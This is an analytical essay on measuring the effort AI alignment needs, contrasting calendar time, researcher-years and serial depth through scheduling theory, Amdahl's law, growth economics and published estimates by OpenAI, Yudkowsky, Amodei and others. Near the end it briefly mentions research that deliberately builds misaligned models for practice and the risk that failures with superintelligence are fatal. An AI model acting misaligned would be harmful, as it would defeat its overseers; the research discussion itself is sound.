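# Calendar time, researcher-years and serial depth: three ways to measure the effort that AI alignment needs

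## What do calendar time, researcher-years and serial depth measure?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. People often estimate the remaining work in years, but a year can mean elapsed time, an amount of labour, or the length of a sequence of steps that must be done in order. A small hypothetical project shows how these differ.

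Suppose a group of four wants to know why old stone bridges crack. One member first spends a year devising a way to inspect them. The group then inspects twelve bridges. Each inspection takes one person half a year, two people cannot share one, and no inspection needs the result of another. Finally, one member spends half a year turning the twelve results into an explanation. The project takes three years of calendar time, since four people need three rounds of half a year to inspect twelve bridges. The labour adds up to seven and a half researcher-years: one for the method, six for the inspections and a half for the explanation. The longest chain of dependent steps, from the method through any one inspection to the explanation, takes two years.

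The same project would take twelve people two years. It would still take two years with a hundred people, because most of them would have no bridge to inspect. One person working alone would need seven and a half years. The number of people can change the calendar time, but not the labour or the chain.

### The three units

Calendar time is the time that passes between two dates, however many people are working. It matters for alignment because capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer, sets the deadline. Many capabilities researchers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and alignment research has until such systems arrive. How much must be ready by then depends somewhat on what alignment is taken to include. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research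 Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Someone who considers only behaviour may well arrive at a smaller estimate, whether in calendar time, researcher-years or serial depth.

A researcher-year is one researcher working for one year, and adding up everyone's researcher-years gives the total work. The total counts only time spent working, so it can be smaller than the number of years paid for. If the bridge group had kept all four members on salary for the full three years, it would have paid for twelve researcher-years but got only seven and a half of work, because three people would have been idle during the first year and the last six months. The labour doesn't have to come from people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models capabilities research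 with a "research clock" that counts accumulated research capacity instead of months. The clock runs more slowly when developers give research a smaller share of their computing power, and in the paper's worked scenario, halving research delays completion by 4.1 months.

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The twelve inspections add only half a year to it because they are parallelizable work, which people can split up and do at the same time. One can measure serial depth in steps (three, for the bridges) or in serial years, where a serial year is the part of the chain that takes one year at normal human speed. Three steps might take an afternoon or a century, so the number of steps gives no total time unless the length of each step is known. The number of serial years gives the time for human researchers, and dividing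 it by a speedup gives the time for faster ones. A researcher working ten times as fast as a person would finish the two-year bridge chain in about ten weeks, while a thousand extra researchers at ordinary speed would not shorten it at all. The time floor is the shortest elapsed time possible with unlimited researchers, and it depends on the serial depth and the speed of each step.

A problem's serial depth also depends on the tools used to solve it, so any estimate of it assumes a particular approach. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they cannot double productivity in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds.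 With an accurate enough simulator of the production line, they could run many of the tests at once, and fewer steps would have to happen one after another.

### From software schedules to alignment

The distinction is older than the field of alignment. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks argued that software projects finish late partly because managers plan them in man-months. A project's cost varies as the number of workers times the number of months, but its progress does not. Workers and months are interchangeable only when people can divide a task and work without talking to each other, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton. Pregnancy is the opposite extreme, since it lasts nine months however many women are assigned to it. Brooks thought that many software tasks resemble pregnancy because debugging is sequential.

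Brooks's second explanation for why extra workers help less than expected is that they must be trained and coordinated, which is separate from the problem of sequence. If every part of the job must be separately coordinated with every other part, the coordination effort grows as n(n − 1)/2 for n workers, so three workers need three times as much as two, and four need six times as much. In one of his examples, three people have four months to finish a job of twelve man-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, leaving nine man-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people, and an experienced member spends a month training them. At the end of the third month, more than seven man-months of work remain for five people with one month left, and the job finishes as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks's law is therefore that adding people to a late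 software project makes it later, though Brooks himself called this an outrageous oversimplification.

Sequential constraints and coordination problems look alike from outside, since either can keep a project from finishing sooner when a manager hires more people. Better organisation can reduce the time lost to coordination, but a step that needs an earlier result has to wait for it however the work is organised. Brooks distinguished the two in his closing rule: the number of months depends on a project's sequential constraints, and the maximum number of workers depends on how many independent subtasks it has. Many later writers, on alignment and on science in general, take poor returns to extra staff as a sign of serial depth without checking whether coordination is the cause.

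Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) extended the idea from project schedules to the history of technology in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a study of whether AI that improves AI would lead to runaway progress. He argues that the eleventh century differs from the twenty-first mainly in time, and that time as an economic resource is the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity and told others about it. He suggests "serial causal depth" as a more descriptive name for this resource.

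Yudkowsky's example from industry is the chip maker Intel. It spent about 17 percent of its sales on research and development, so doubling its research staff would have been hard but possible. Intel had not done so to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky infers that the company expected its largest gains to come from discoveries that it could make only after the current ones. If all the gains had been one step away, twice as many researchers would have reached them in half the time. The inference is loose. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also be waiting to build on discoveries made outside the company. The extra training and coordination that Brooks described could also explain the hiring decision, even if no long chain of discoveries was involved.

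The study's clearest examples come from brains and computers, where steps can be counted. A human neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so one second of thought can involve billions of neurons but no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule. If people had talked without a break for the last 150,000 years, with one utterance every five seconds, the longest possible conversation would contain about 10<sup>12</sup> statements. A 2013 processor performed about 10<sup>14</sup> successive events in a day. The higher count doesn't mean the processor did more thinking than humanity, because each event is very small (a multiplication, say) and step counts can be compared only when the steps are of the same kind.

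Yudkowsky argued that the amount by which faster thinking would shorten a chain depends on what the researchers are waiting for. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time, whereas theoretical mathematics is limited almost entirely by the speed of thought. He thought most fields were closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep, which would make no sense if instruments were the scarce resource. A serial year of thinking and a serial year of waiting for an instrument are therefore equally long for a human team, but faster thinking shortens only the first. Calendar time can also overstate serial depth. Yudkowsky guessed that the thoughts that had to follow one another to get from his 1997 views to his 2013 views would fill about twenty days of those sixteen years.

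The study also makes the broader claim that science scales better with time than with population, so that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people. Yudkowsky saw no more relative change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, though he admitted that this was a distant impression of fields mostly not his own. He considered serial depth as an explanation but put more weight on faults of scientific institutions, which would not necessarily limit a single AI spread over more hardware. His reading of the record is thus compatible with a fairly short serial chain.

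Yudkowsky applied the idea to alignment in the same year. His June 2013 post *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* asked whether people worried about AI should welcome slow economic growth. FAI is "Friendly AI", his term at the time for AI with goals that are good for people. He thought the most likely cause of failure was the total serial research depth needed for a theory of AI that stays stable while it improves itself. He saw this work as mathematical and dependent on insight, whereas developers could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many pieces with the help of raw computing power. He therefore expected unfriendly AI to benefit more from the additional people and computers of a growing economy. He would have preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035.

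*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepted his other assumptions but reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that when an economy grows without adding many people, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, so this kind of growth resembles slowing time down. Yudkowsky counted the calendar years before the deadline, while the reply counted how much sequential work fits into each year. Growth could easily change both, so its net effect depends on whether it brings the deadline forward by more than it speeds up each researcher's work.

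The philosopher Toby Ord discussed serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which asks when work against threats to humanity's survival or long-term future does the most good. Waiting can help because people see a danger more clearly when it is close, and early work may go to the wrong problem. The reasons to start early include changing course, building up skills, recruiting, and serial depth. Some work must be done in order, just as builders cannot put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first. If a risk calls for a long run of deep research, starting early avoids crowding the labour into parallel work at the end, where each extra researcher adds less. Ord cited *The Mythical Man-Month* for this effect, but he was less certain of serial depth than of any other factor on his list.

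Later writers did not always take up the idea. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) addressed Ord's question with a model in which the chance of solving AI safety rises with the logarithm of the total resources spent before the solution is due. It suggested measuring those resources in dollars or researcher-years. Such a model treats ten people working for ten years the same as a hundred people working for one. Five years later, someone posted the question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* online, having seen Yudkowsky make the claim a few times but found no article that explained it. The answers cited the post of June 2013 and an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appeared to reject the claim. By 2022 the distinction, now with a numerical model, was part of a debate within the field about which research to do.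 Some researchers defended projects that advance both alignment and capabilities, arguing that alignment gained more. The objection was that such a project may add parallelizable work, which the field could get in other ways, while reducing the calendar time that the long chain of serial work needs.

### Why the units run together

All three quantities are measured in years, but the same number implies very different things for each. Suppose someone says that alignment needs thirty years. If those are researcher-years, and the work divides well, thirty people could finish in about a year. If they are serial years, no number of people working at human speed could finish in less than thirty. If they are calendar years, the estimate is a forecast that assumes a particular level of staffing and speed, and it goes out of date when either changes.

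Everyday experience does little to correct the habit, because the three measures agree when one person works alone on a single line of thought. A novelist who spends three years on a book, building each chapter on the one before, has used three calendar years, three years of labour and three serial years. Even a lone worker whose tasks don't depend on each other will hardly notice a difference. The solitary bridge inspector spends seven and a half calendar years and the same amount of labour. The chain of dependent tasks is still only two years long, but someone who can do only one task at a time has no reason to find that out. The measures start to differ when a second person joins or when a worker is faster than a human.

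Three disputes about alignment depend on the difference between these measures. The first is whether a larger field can make up for having less time. The second is what alignment would gain from a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown of capabilities research while alignment research continues. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a twelve-month pause. The third is whether automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human help, add serial depth or only researcher-years. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five such agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

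## How are the three units related?

One can relate the units exactly by drawing a project as a graph. Each task is a point labelled with the time it takes, and an arrow runs from a task to every task that needs its result. In the project on stone bridges, twelve arrows lead from the inspection method to the inspections and twelve more from the inspections to the explanation, but no arrow joins one inspection to another. The times for all the tasks add up to the total work W, which is seven and a half researcher-years, and those along the longest path add up to the depth D, which is two serial years.

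In *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, Graham (1966) used such graphs to study computers with several processors. Each processor finished one task before starting another, and a free processor took up a new task as soon as one was ready. Computer scientists call a schedule greedy if no worker is ever idle while a task is ready. The same mathematics applies to researchers if they all work at the same speed and each can do any task.

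### Limits on the elapsed time

Suppose p researchers take time T to finish. They do at most p researcher-years of work in a year, so T is at least W/p. T is also at least D, because the tasks on the longest path must be done one after another. Lecturers at MIT (2024) call these limits the work law and the span law, using "span" to mean depth. Princeton's *Parallel schedules* combines them, stating that the elapsed time is at least the larger of W/p and D.

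An upper limit follows from Graham's analysis of idle time. In a greedy schedule, a researcher is idle only when every unstarted task is still waiting for some other result. Graham showed that one can therefore pick out a single chain of dependent tasks such that, whenever anybody is idle, somebody else is working on that chain. The chain takes at most D years, and at most p − 1 people can be idle at any moment, so the team loses at most (p − 1)D researcher-years. Its total time, p × T, is the work plus the idle time, and so is at most W + (p − 1)D. Dividing by p gives the upper limit, and the full result is

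max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ (W − D)/p + D

Brent proved the same upper limit in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) for computations in which every operation takes one unit of time. With unlimited processors, such a computation takes D steps, some with many operations and some with few. A machine with p processors can go through the steps in order, doing each step's operations p at a time. Processors can be idle only in the last round of a step, so the loss is again at most (p − 1)D.

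If four people work on the stone bridges, the formula gives between 2 and 3.4 years, and the project takes three. With twelve people it gives between 2 and 2.5 years, and the project takes two. The upper limit is always less than twice the lower one, so, as the MIT lecturers show, any greedy schedule takes less than twice as long as the best possible schedule.

Lecture notes from NYU call the ratio W/D the parallelism of a computation. It is the largest factor by which extra workers can speed up the work, and for the bridges it is 3.75. Doubling a team nearly halves the elapsed time when the team is much smaller than W/D, but changes almost nothing when the team is much larger.

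### What the limits assume

Nobody can calculate W or D without a list of the tasks and their lengths. Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies*, a set of lecture slides, warns that task times are often unknown even for computer programs. The tasks in a research project are harder to list than those in a program, because a result can make a planned task pointless or reveal a new one. The project's full task graph may not exist until the project is over.

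The lower limit also assumes that people do the tasks in the best order. Graham gave an example with three processors and seven tasks, six of which take one unit of time and one of which takes three. The processors finish after five units if they leave the long task until last, but after three if one of them starts it immediately. Finding the best order for a large graph is usually NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

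A larger team can even be slower if its tasks are poorly ordered. Suppose that everyone takes the next available task from a fixed priority list. An extra worker changes when tasks finish, so somebody may start a long, unimportant task just before an urgent one becomes available. Graham proved that going from n workers to n′ can lengthen a project by a factor of at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′. A team that grew from ten to forty could thus take up to 22.5 percent longer, though some other list would always avoid the loss. Brooks blamed training and communication when software projects slowed down after hiring, but this delay can occur without either.

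These formulas assume that coordination takes no time. Brent explicitly ignored the time that processors spend fetching data, storing results and communicating. The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) estimated that, on a real machine, two processors sharing their memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but do only 1.8 times the work, because they would sometimes interfere with each other. Brooks's coordination formula gives 780 pairs of people for a team of forty and 499,500 for a team of a thousand. A real research field avoids most of those pairs, but not all, by dividing into groups.

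A graph describes only one approach to the work, and Brent's paper is mainly about reducing the depth by switching to another. For example, an arithmetic expression with 1,000 numbers can be nested so that each of its 999 operations needs the result of the one before. Brent showed how to rewrite any such expression so that a computer with enough processors can evaluate it in about 40 steps. The rewritten expression can need up to ten times as many operations, so with ten processors it isn't guaranteed to be faster. With a hundred, it is guaranteed to take at most about 140 steps.

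Not every chain can be shortened like this. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulations, are inherently serial. A research plan may have a long chain because the problem requires it, or only because nobody has found a plan with a shorter one.

### A model with 1,000 researcher-years

The numerical model from the 2022 debate about alignment and capabilities research supplies values for W and D. In this model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into 180 chunks that each take one person five years. The remaining 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and adding people cannot speed up any of them. The researcher who proposed the model concluded that if AGI were 26 years away, work that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if it also completed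 all 900 parallelizable researcher-years.

The 900 researcher-years include only useful work. In a version the researcher considered more realistic, 1,800 people work for ten years, but only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. Such a field would need 18,000 researcher-years of work to get 900 useful ones.

The description leaves out the graph's arrows, which the conclusion depends on. Twenty-six years can be enough, and 24 too few, only if D lies between those two numbers. The four long chunks must therefore run in parallel, which makes D 25 years. If even two of them had to run in sequence, the longest chain would take 50 years. A long chunk also can't depend on a five-year chunk, since the two together would take 30 years. The short chunks can depend on each other to some extent, because a chain of five takes only 25 years.

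The model can easily be read differently. One reader restated it as three stages that had to happen in sequence, each lasting at least five years, for a minimum of fifteen. The original argument also included the possibility that the field might have to replace its basic concepts three times in succession. The arithmetic about 24 and 26 years holds only if the model treats those replacements as steps inside a 25-year chunk.

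If the long chunks run in parallel and the short ones are independent, W/D is 40. The table gives the elapsed time in years for four team sizes. It shows the two limits and the elapsed time if the team starts the long chunks immediately or leaves them until last.

| Researchers | Lower limit | Long chunks first | Long chunks last | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 115 | 122.5 |
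| 40 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 49.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 34.8 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 26.0 |

Forty researchers are exactly enough to reach the time floor. Four of them spend 25 years on one long chunk each, while the other 36 complete five short chunks each, and nobody is idle. With 39 researchers, five short chunks would be left over at year 25, and the work would take 30 years. With more than forty, the short chunks are finished earlier, but the work still takes 25 years. There are only 184 chunks in total, so any researchers beyond that number have nothing to do.

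The claim that two years would be fatal thus holds only if there is a floor of 25 years, at least forty researchers do useful work, and four of them begin the long chunks within the first year. A field of twenty would need at least 50 years, so it would miss a 26-year deadline as well as a 24-year one. Adding researchers could give it a chance of meeting the longer deadline, and the two years would matter only then.

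If the four long chunks have to be done in sequence, the work is still 1,000 researcher-years, but D is 100 years and W/D falls to ten. Ten researchers then need between 100 and 190 years, forty between 100 and 122.5, a hundred between 100 and 109, and a thousand between 100 and 100.9. Ten people can finish in 100 years, as fast as a thousand can, if one person at a time works on the long chunks while the other nine do the 900 researcher-years of short chunks.

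A 100-year chain doesn't make the two years more valuable, because a field could finish only about a quarter of it in either 24 or 26 years. The two years could still be valuable if a partly finished chain were useful, or if AGI might turn out to be a century away. But the original argument works only when the deadline is close to the minimum time the chain requires, so someone who is sure of a 100-year chain and a 26-year deadline cannot use it.

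### Amdahl's law

Someone told that a tenth of the work is serial might instead use Amdahl's law, which would give a different answer. Amdahl made his argument in a 1967 paper, without an equation. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed in production runs were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and that this part appeared to be sequential. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve that share, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit parallel machines to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

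Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now carries Amdahl's name. If a single worker would spend a share s of the total time on serial parts, then p workers speed up the job by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/p)

With unlimited workers, the speedup factor approaches 1/s. In the alignment model s is a tenth, so the speedup is at most tenfold and the work takes at least 100 years. This is four times the minimum when the long chunks are done in parallel.

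The difference comes from treating the serial tenth as a single thread. Putting D = sW into Brent's upper limit gives Amdahl's formula, which describes a team in which one person does all the serial work while the others wait, and then everyone shares the rest. Ten researchers working like this would take 190 years. In the alignment model, four people can do serial work at once while the others do the short chunks. The floor therefore depends on how the serial work is arranged as well as on its share of the labour. With the same serial tenth, the floor is 25 years if the four chunks run side by side, 50 if they form two chains of two, and 100 if they form one chain.

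Gustafson had a different objection to the law, that it holds the size of the problem fixed. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics applications on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but they measured 1,016 to 1,021. The measured speedups were higher because users given a bigger machine simulate something in finer detail, which adds parallel work and leaves the serial part about the same. Gustafson proposed holding the running time constant and asking how much more the larger machine can do in it.

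A larger alignment field might grow in the same way, by testing more systems more thoroughly. In the alignment model, a thousand researchers employed for 25 years could do 24,900 researcher-years of parallelizable work, compared with 900 in the original plan. The extra work might be worthwhile because it could catch mistakes. But Gustafson's speedups compare the large machine's time with the time one processor would need for the *enlarged* problem. They do not shorten the serial part, so a field with a deadline would still need 25 years.

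### The exponent λ

Economists usually describe research without listing any tasks. Their standard equation comes from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, it reads

(1/A) dA/dt = θA<sup>−β</sup>I<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research input (the number of researchers, for example) and θ is a constant. The left side is the proportional growth rate of technology. A positive β means new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the rate of progress by N<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is called the parallelization exponent. An earlier growth model had β = 0 and λ = 1, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubled the growth rate. Jones rejected this kind of prediction because it did not fit the record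 of industrialized economies.

The main reason for a λ below 1 is what economists call "stepping on toes". When more people search for ideas at the same time, more of them find the same ones. A patent race is a typical case, since several firms may run nearly identical programmes and only one can get the patent.

To compare the equation with the task graph, suppose the number of researchers stays constant and the goal is a fixed level of A. The elapsed time is then a constant divided by I<sup>λ</sup>, and β affects only the constant. If one researcher would need 1,000 years, p researchers would need 1,000/p<sup>λ</sup> years. The last column below uses λ = 0.75 as an illustration.

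| Researchers | Task graph, D = 25 | Task graph, D = 100 | Amdahl's law | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 to 122.5 years | 100 to 190 years | 190 years | 178 years |
| 40 | 25 to 49.4 years | 100 to 122.5 years | 122.5 years | 63 years |
| 100 | 25 to 34.8 years | 100 to 109 years | 109 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 25 to 26.0 years | 100 to 100.9 years | 100.9 years | 5.6 years |

The exponent gives a longer time than the 25-year graph for small teams and a much shorter one for large teams. Ten researchers lose a good deal of time to duplication, which the graph leaves out. With the exponent, a thousand researchers finish in less than six years, and a million would finish in under twelve days. As long as λ is above zero, adding enough people can make the time as short as anyone likes. To fix this, Trammell proposes a ceiling on how much research effort can be used at once with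 the tools of the day.

The equation also changes the total labour. In a task graph, the work stays at 1,000 researcher-years whatever the team size, and a team that is too large has idle members. Under the equation with λ = 0.75, all thousand researchers are busy for 5.6 years and use 5,600 researcher-years, most of it on duplication. An estimate in researcher-years therefore means little under this equation unless it comes with a team size.

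Economists have found λ hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which fits the idea of stepping on toes. But an analyst first has to decide whose research to count. For chess programs, the count could include only the people working on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs, and in a young field the narrower count can grow much faster. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than λ = 0, which would mean that researchers make no difference.

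Growth rates alone are also not enough to determine λ. When research input and technology both grow steadily, the growth rate of technology divided by that of research input equals λ/β, and the simplest estimates give only this ratio. A ratio of one could mean that λ and β are both 1 or that they are both 0.4. (One participant in an online debate about automated research gave 0.4 as about the harshest value they had heard of.) Both possibilities fit the same steady growth. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold, progress would speed up ten times with λ = 1 and only about two and a half times with λ = 0.4.

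People in the same debate disagreed about whether toy task graphs were worth drawing. One thought they would help, because the others were only trading intuitions about whether AI research was deep and narrow, or wide with a way around every slow step. Another expected to learn more from the economics literature and from how parallel AI research already was. The economists' approach has data behind it, whereas nobody has a list of alignment's tasks. But data can cover only the team sizes that have existed. In the 25-year graph, with well-ordered tasks, the exponent is 1 up to forty researchers and 0 beyond that. An economist who studied that field while it grew from ten people to twenty would find perfect parallelization and no evidence of the limit at forty.

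### What changes each unit

Doubling the size of a team of forty still leaves the alignment model taking 25 years, but doubling the researchers' speed cuts that to 12.5, provided no step involves waiting for something they cannot hurry. Amdahl made the similar point about computers in 1967 that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

Faster researchers also use fewer researcher-years, since each gets more done in a year, while the depth stays at 25 serial years.

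Moving the deadline changes the calendar time available and the number of people required, but not the task graph. In the alignment model, the work requires twenty researchers with 50 years and forty with 26, while with 24 no number is enough. The deadline depends on capabilities research, which has its own task graph. One reader of the 2022 model pointed out that if this graph also has a long serial part, research that advances only the parallelizable part may hardly bring AGI closer. The argument about two lost years would then apply to only some capabilities work.

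Removing a step always saves labour, but it reduces the depth only if the step is on every longest chain. Suppose that two of the four 25-year chunks become unnecessary. If the chunks run side by side, the depth stays at 25 years because two others remain. If they run in sequence, the depth falls from 100 years to 50.

The table applies these changes to the alignment model, with the long chunks side by side except where it states otherwise.

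| Change | Calendar time needed | Researcher-years needed | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people join | Falls until the team reaches 40, then stays at 25 years | Unchanged at 1,000, unless coordination or duplication adds work | Unchanged at 25 serial years |
| Each person works twice as fast | Halves, and the floor falls to 12.5 years | Halves to 500 | Unchanged at 25 serial years |
| The deadline moves two years closer | Unchanged, but two fewer years are available | Unchanged at 1,000 | Unchanged at 25 serial years |
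| Two of the 25-year chunks become unnecessary | Falls from 100 years to 95 for 10 people; unchanged for 40 or more | Falls to 950 | Unchanged at 25 serial years; in sequence, falls from 100 to 50 |

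## Which unit do published estimates of alignment effort use?

Published estimates of how much effort alignment needs usually give only one number, most often an amount of calendar time. Of eight estimates made from 2022 to 2026 by people who disagree about how hard the problem is, four are in calendar time, one is in researcher-years and two have no unit. The eighth, the model with 1,000 researcher-years, is the only one that includes a serial depth.

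### OpenAI's four-year goal

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, "in four years". It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then but gave no number of researchers. Jan Leike, who led the new team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the pledge was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total, as AIwire reported in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

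The team chose four years as a goal, not by estimating the work. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said that the team wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable and would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. Working backwards from mid-2027, he said the team should have mostly finished building an automated alignment researcher by mid-2026, and should know which techniques could align it by mid-2025. The automated researcher would then help solve the rest. Leike added that the project might take longer if AI models weren't capable enough by then, and that the plan would have to change if superintelligence came sooner.

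Leike's plan contains a chain of dependent steps. He expected a human-level automated researcher to start by finding out how to align its own, more capable successor, rather than by working on superintelligence. The successor would then continue the work. He mentioned that large training runs usually take a few months. If every generation needed a three-month run, at most four could follow one another in a year, however many copies of each were working. Leike did not say how many generations the plan would need.

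OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. Leike moved to Anthropic, another AI company. In January 2026, about two and a half years into the original four-year timeline, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning superintelligence was still "an unsolved problem" but that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". He gave no new date. He argued that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too. That may be true, but we can't estimate from it how long the work would take.

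Leike's post contains one measurement of what AI tools were worth to alignment teams. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep the tools. A manager who would rather have 90 people with the tools than 100 without them must think the tools raise each person's output by at least 11 percent. The poll measures labour and doesn't show whether the longest chain of work was moving any faster.

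### Decades and retries

Yudkowsky's best-known estimate, published in TIME in March 2023, is much longer. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current capabilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take "at least half that long". That would be at least 30 years of calendar time, but he did not say how many people would be working on it.

The missing number matters in a comparison with AI's own history because AI research grew enormously over those decades. If, for example, it grew by 10 percent a year for sixty years, the first half of that period would contain only about 5 percent of the total work. The analogy makes more sense if, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013, science depends much more on time than on the number of scientists.

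Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later gave an answer that depends on retries as well as time, in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humanity would probably manage with "a hundred years and unlimited retries", but would very likely settle on a wrong theory if it had three hundred years and no retries. Their example is that astronomers believed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth, until Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. In their view, the event that revealed a comparable error about superintelligence would kill everyone.

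Retries have to happen one after another, since each depends on what researchers learned from the last failure, so they add to serial depth. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how many retries would be enough. Other researchers think that some of the failures can happen safely. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, recommends in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that researchers deliberately build misaligned models and practise on them. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether the lessons would carry over to superintelligence.

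### A calendar estimate without a field size

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a narrower estimate in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models, and he hopes it will lead to a kind of brain scan that reliably finds their faults. He would bet strongly on reaching that point "within 5-10 years" if the field stays "on its current trajectory".

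The number of researchers could stay constant or grow at a constant rate. Suppose that a hundred people work on interpretability and that solving it takes ten years. If the field stays at a hundred people, the work takes 1,000 researcher-years. If the field grows by 20 percent a year, the work takes about 2,600, and at 50 percent a year, about 11,300. The same calendar estimate is therefore consistent with amounts of labour that differ by a factor of eleven.

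The difference matters for hiring decisions. If the job requires 2,600 researcher-years and can be divided easily among researchers, a field growing by 50 percent a year would finish in about six and a half years instead of ten. But if the ten years are mainly a chain of discoveries that each depend on the last, faster growth would save little or no time. Amodei seems to expect that extra people would help. He asks other companies, academics and neuroscientists to join in, and he writes that recent results have opened up many directions in parallel. He also gives an earlier company goal, to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He doesn't estimate how many years a given number of extra researchers would save.

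Other writers have repeated the number without the condition. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites Amodei when it says AI companies project that it "could take 5–10 years" to understand models reliably. It contrasts this with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. The paper presents one executive's bet as a projection by several companies and doesn't mention that the bet assumed the current trajectory. Policymakers who want to accelerate interpretability would need to know what rate of progress the 5–10 years already assumes.

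Some people avoid the problem by using a ratio. The forum post *Understanding how hard alignment is* divides the years needed to build AGI that people are confident is safe by the years needed to build AGI at all "in the world as it exists today". It estimates that the view at leading AI companies is a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.5, and that many researchers at organisations like Yudkowsky's believe it is 2 or more. If AGI is ten years away, a ratio of 1.5 means a safe version is fifteen years away. But if a breakthrough means AGI takes only five years and the safe version still takes fifteen, the ratio doubles to 3, even though the alignment work hasn't changed.

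### A researcher-year estimate without a calendar

Only one of the eight estimates, in Roger Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), relies on researcher-years alone. Dearnaley started from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic that ranks the possible difficulty of alignment from trivial, through making steam engines, the Apollo Moon programme and P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Dearnaley had AI models roughly estimate the labour behind each project, counting only safety work for steam engines.

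| Project | Researcher-years | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 200 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 |
| P versus NP, unfinished | 3,000 to 6,000 | 55 |
| AI safety and alignment, unfinished | 3,600 to 27,000 | 25 |

The last range is wide partly because different AI models gave answers that hardly overlapped, and Dearnaley could not find out why. He took about 10,000 researcher-years as a middle value. His gut feeling was that this effort had completed about 10 percent of the job, or perhaps 20 percent if the routine work is excluded. One reader objected that a researcher gets more done today than in the nineteenth century. Dearnaley replied that his 10 percent already reflected this, because most of the progress he counted came from the last five years.

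If 10,000 researcher-years are a tenth of the job, 90,000 remain, and how long they take depends on how many people do the work. A crash programme of 18,000 people could finish in five years, and 1,800 people could finish in fifty. A field that has grown by 20 percent a year and accumulated 10,000 researcher-years now has about 1,800 people, so fifty years is roughly how long the present field would take with no further growth. If the field kept growing by 20 percent a year, it would finish in between twelve and thirteen years, and if growth rose to 50 percent, in about seven and a half.

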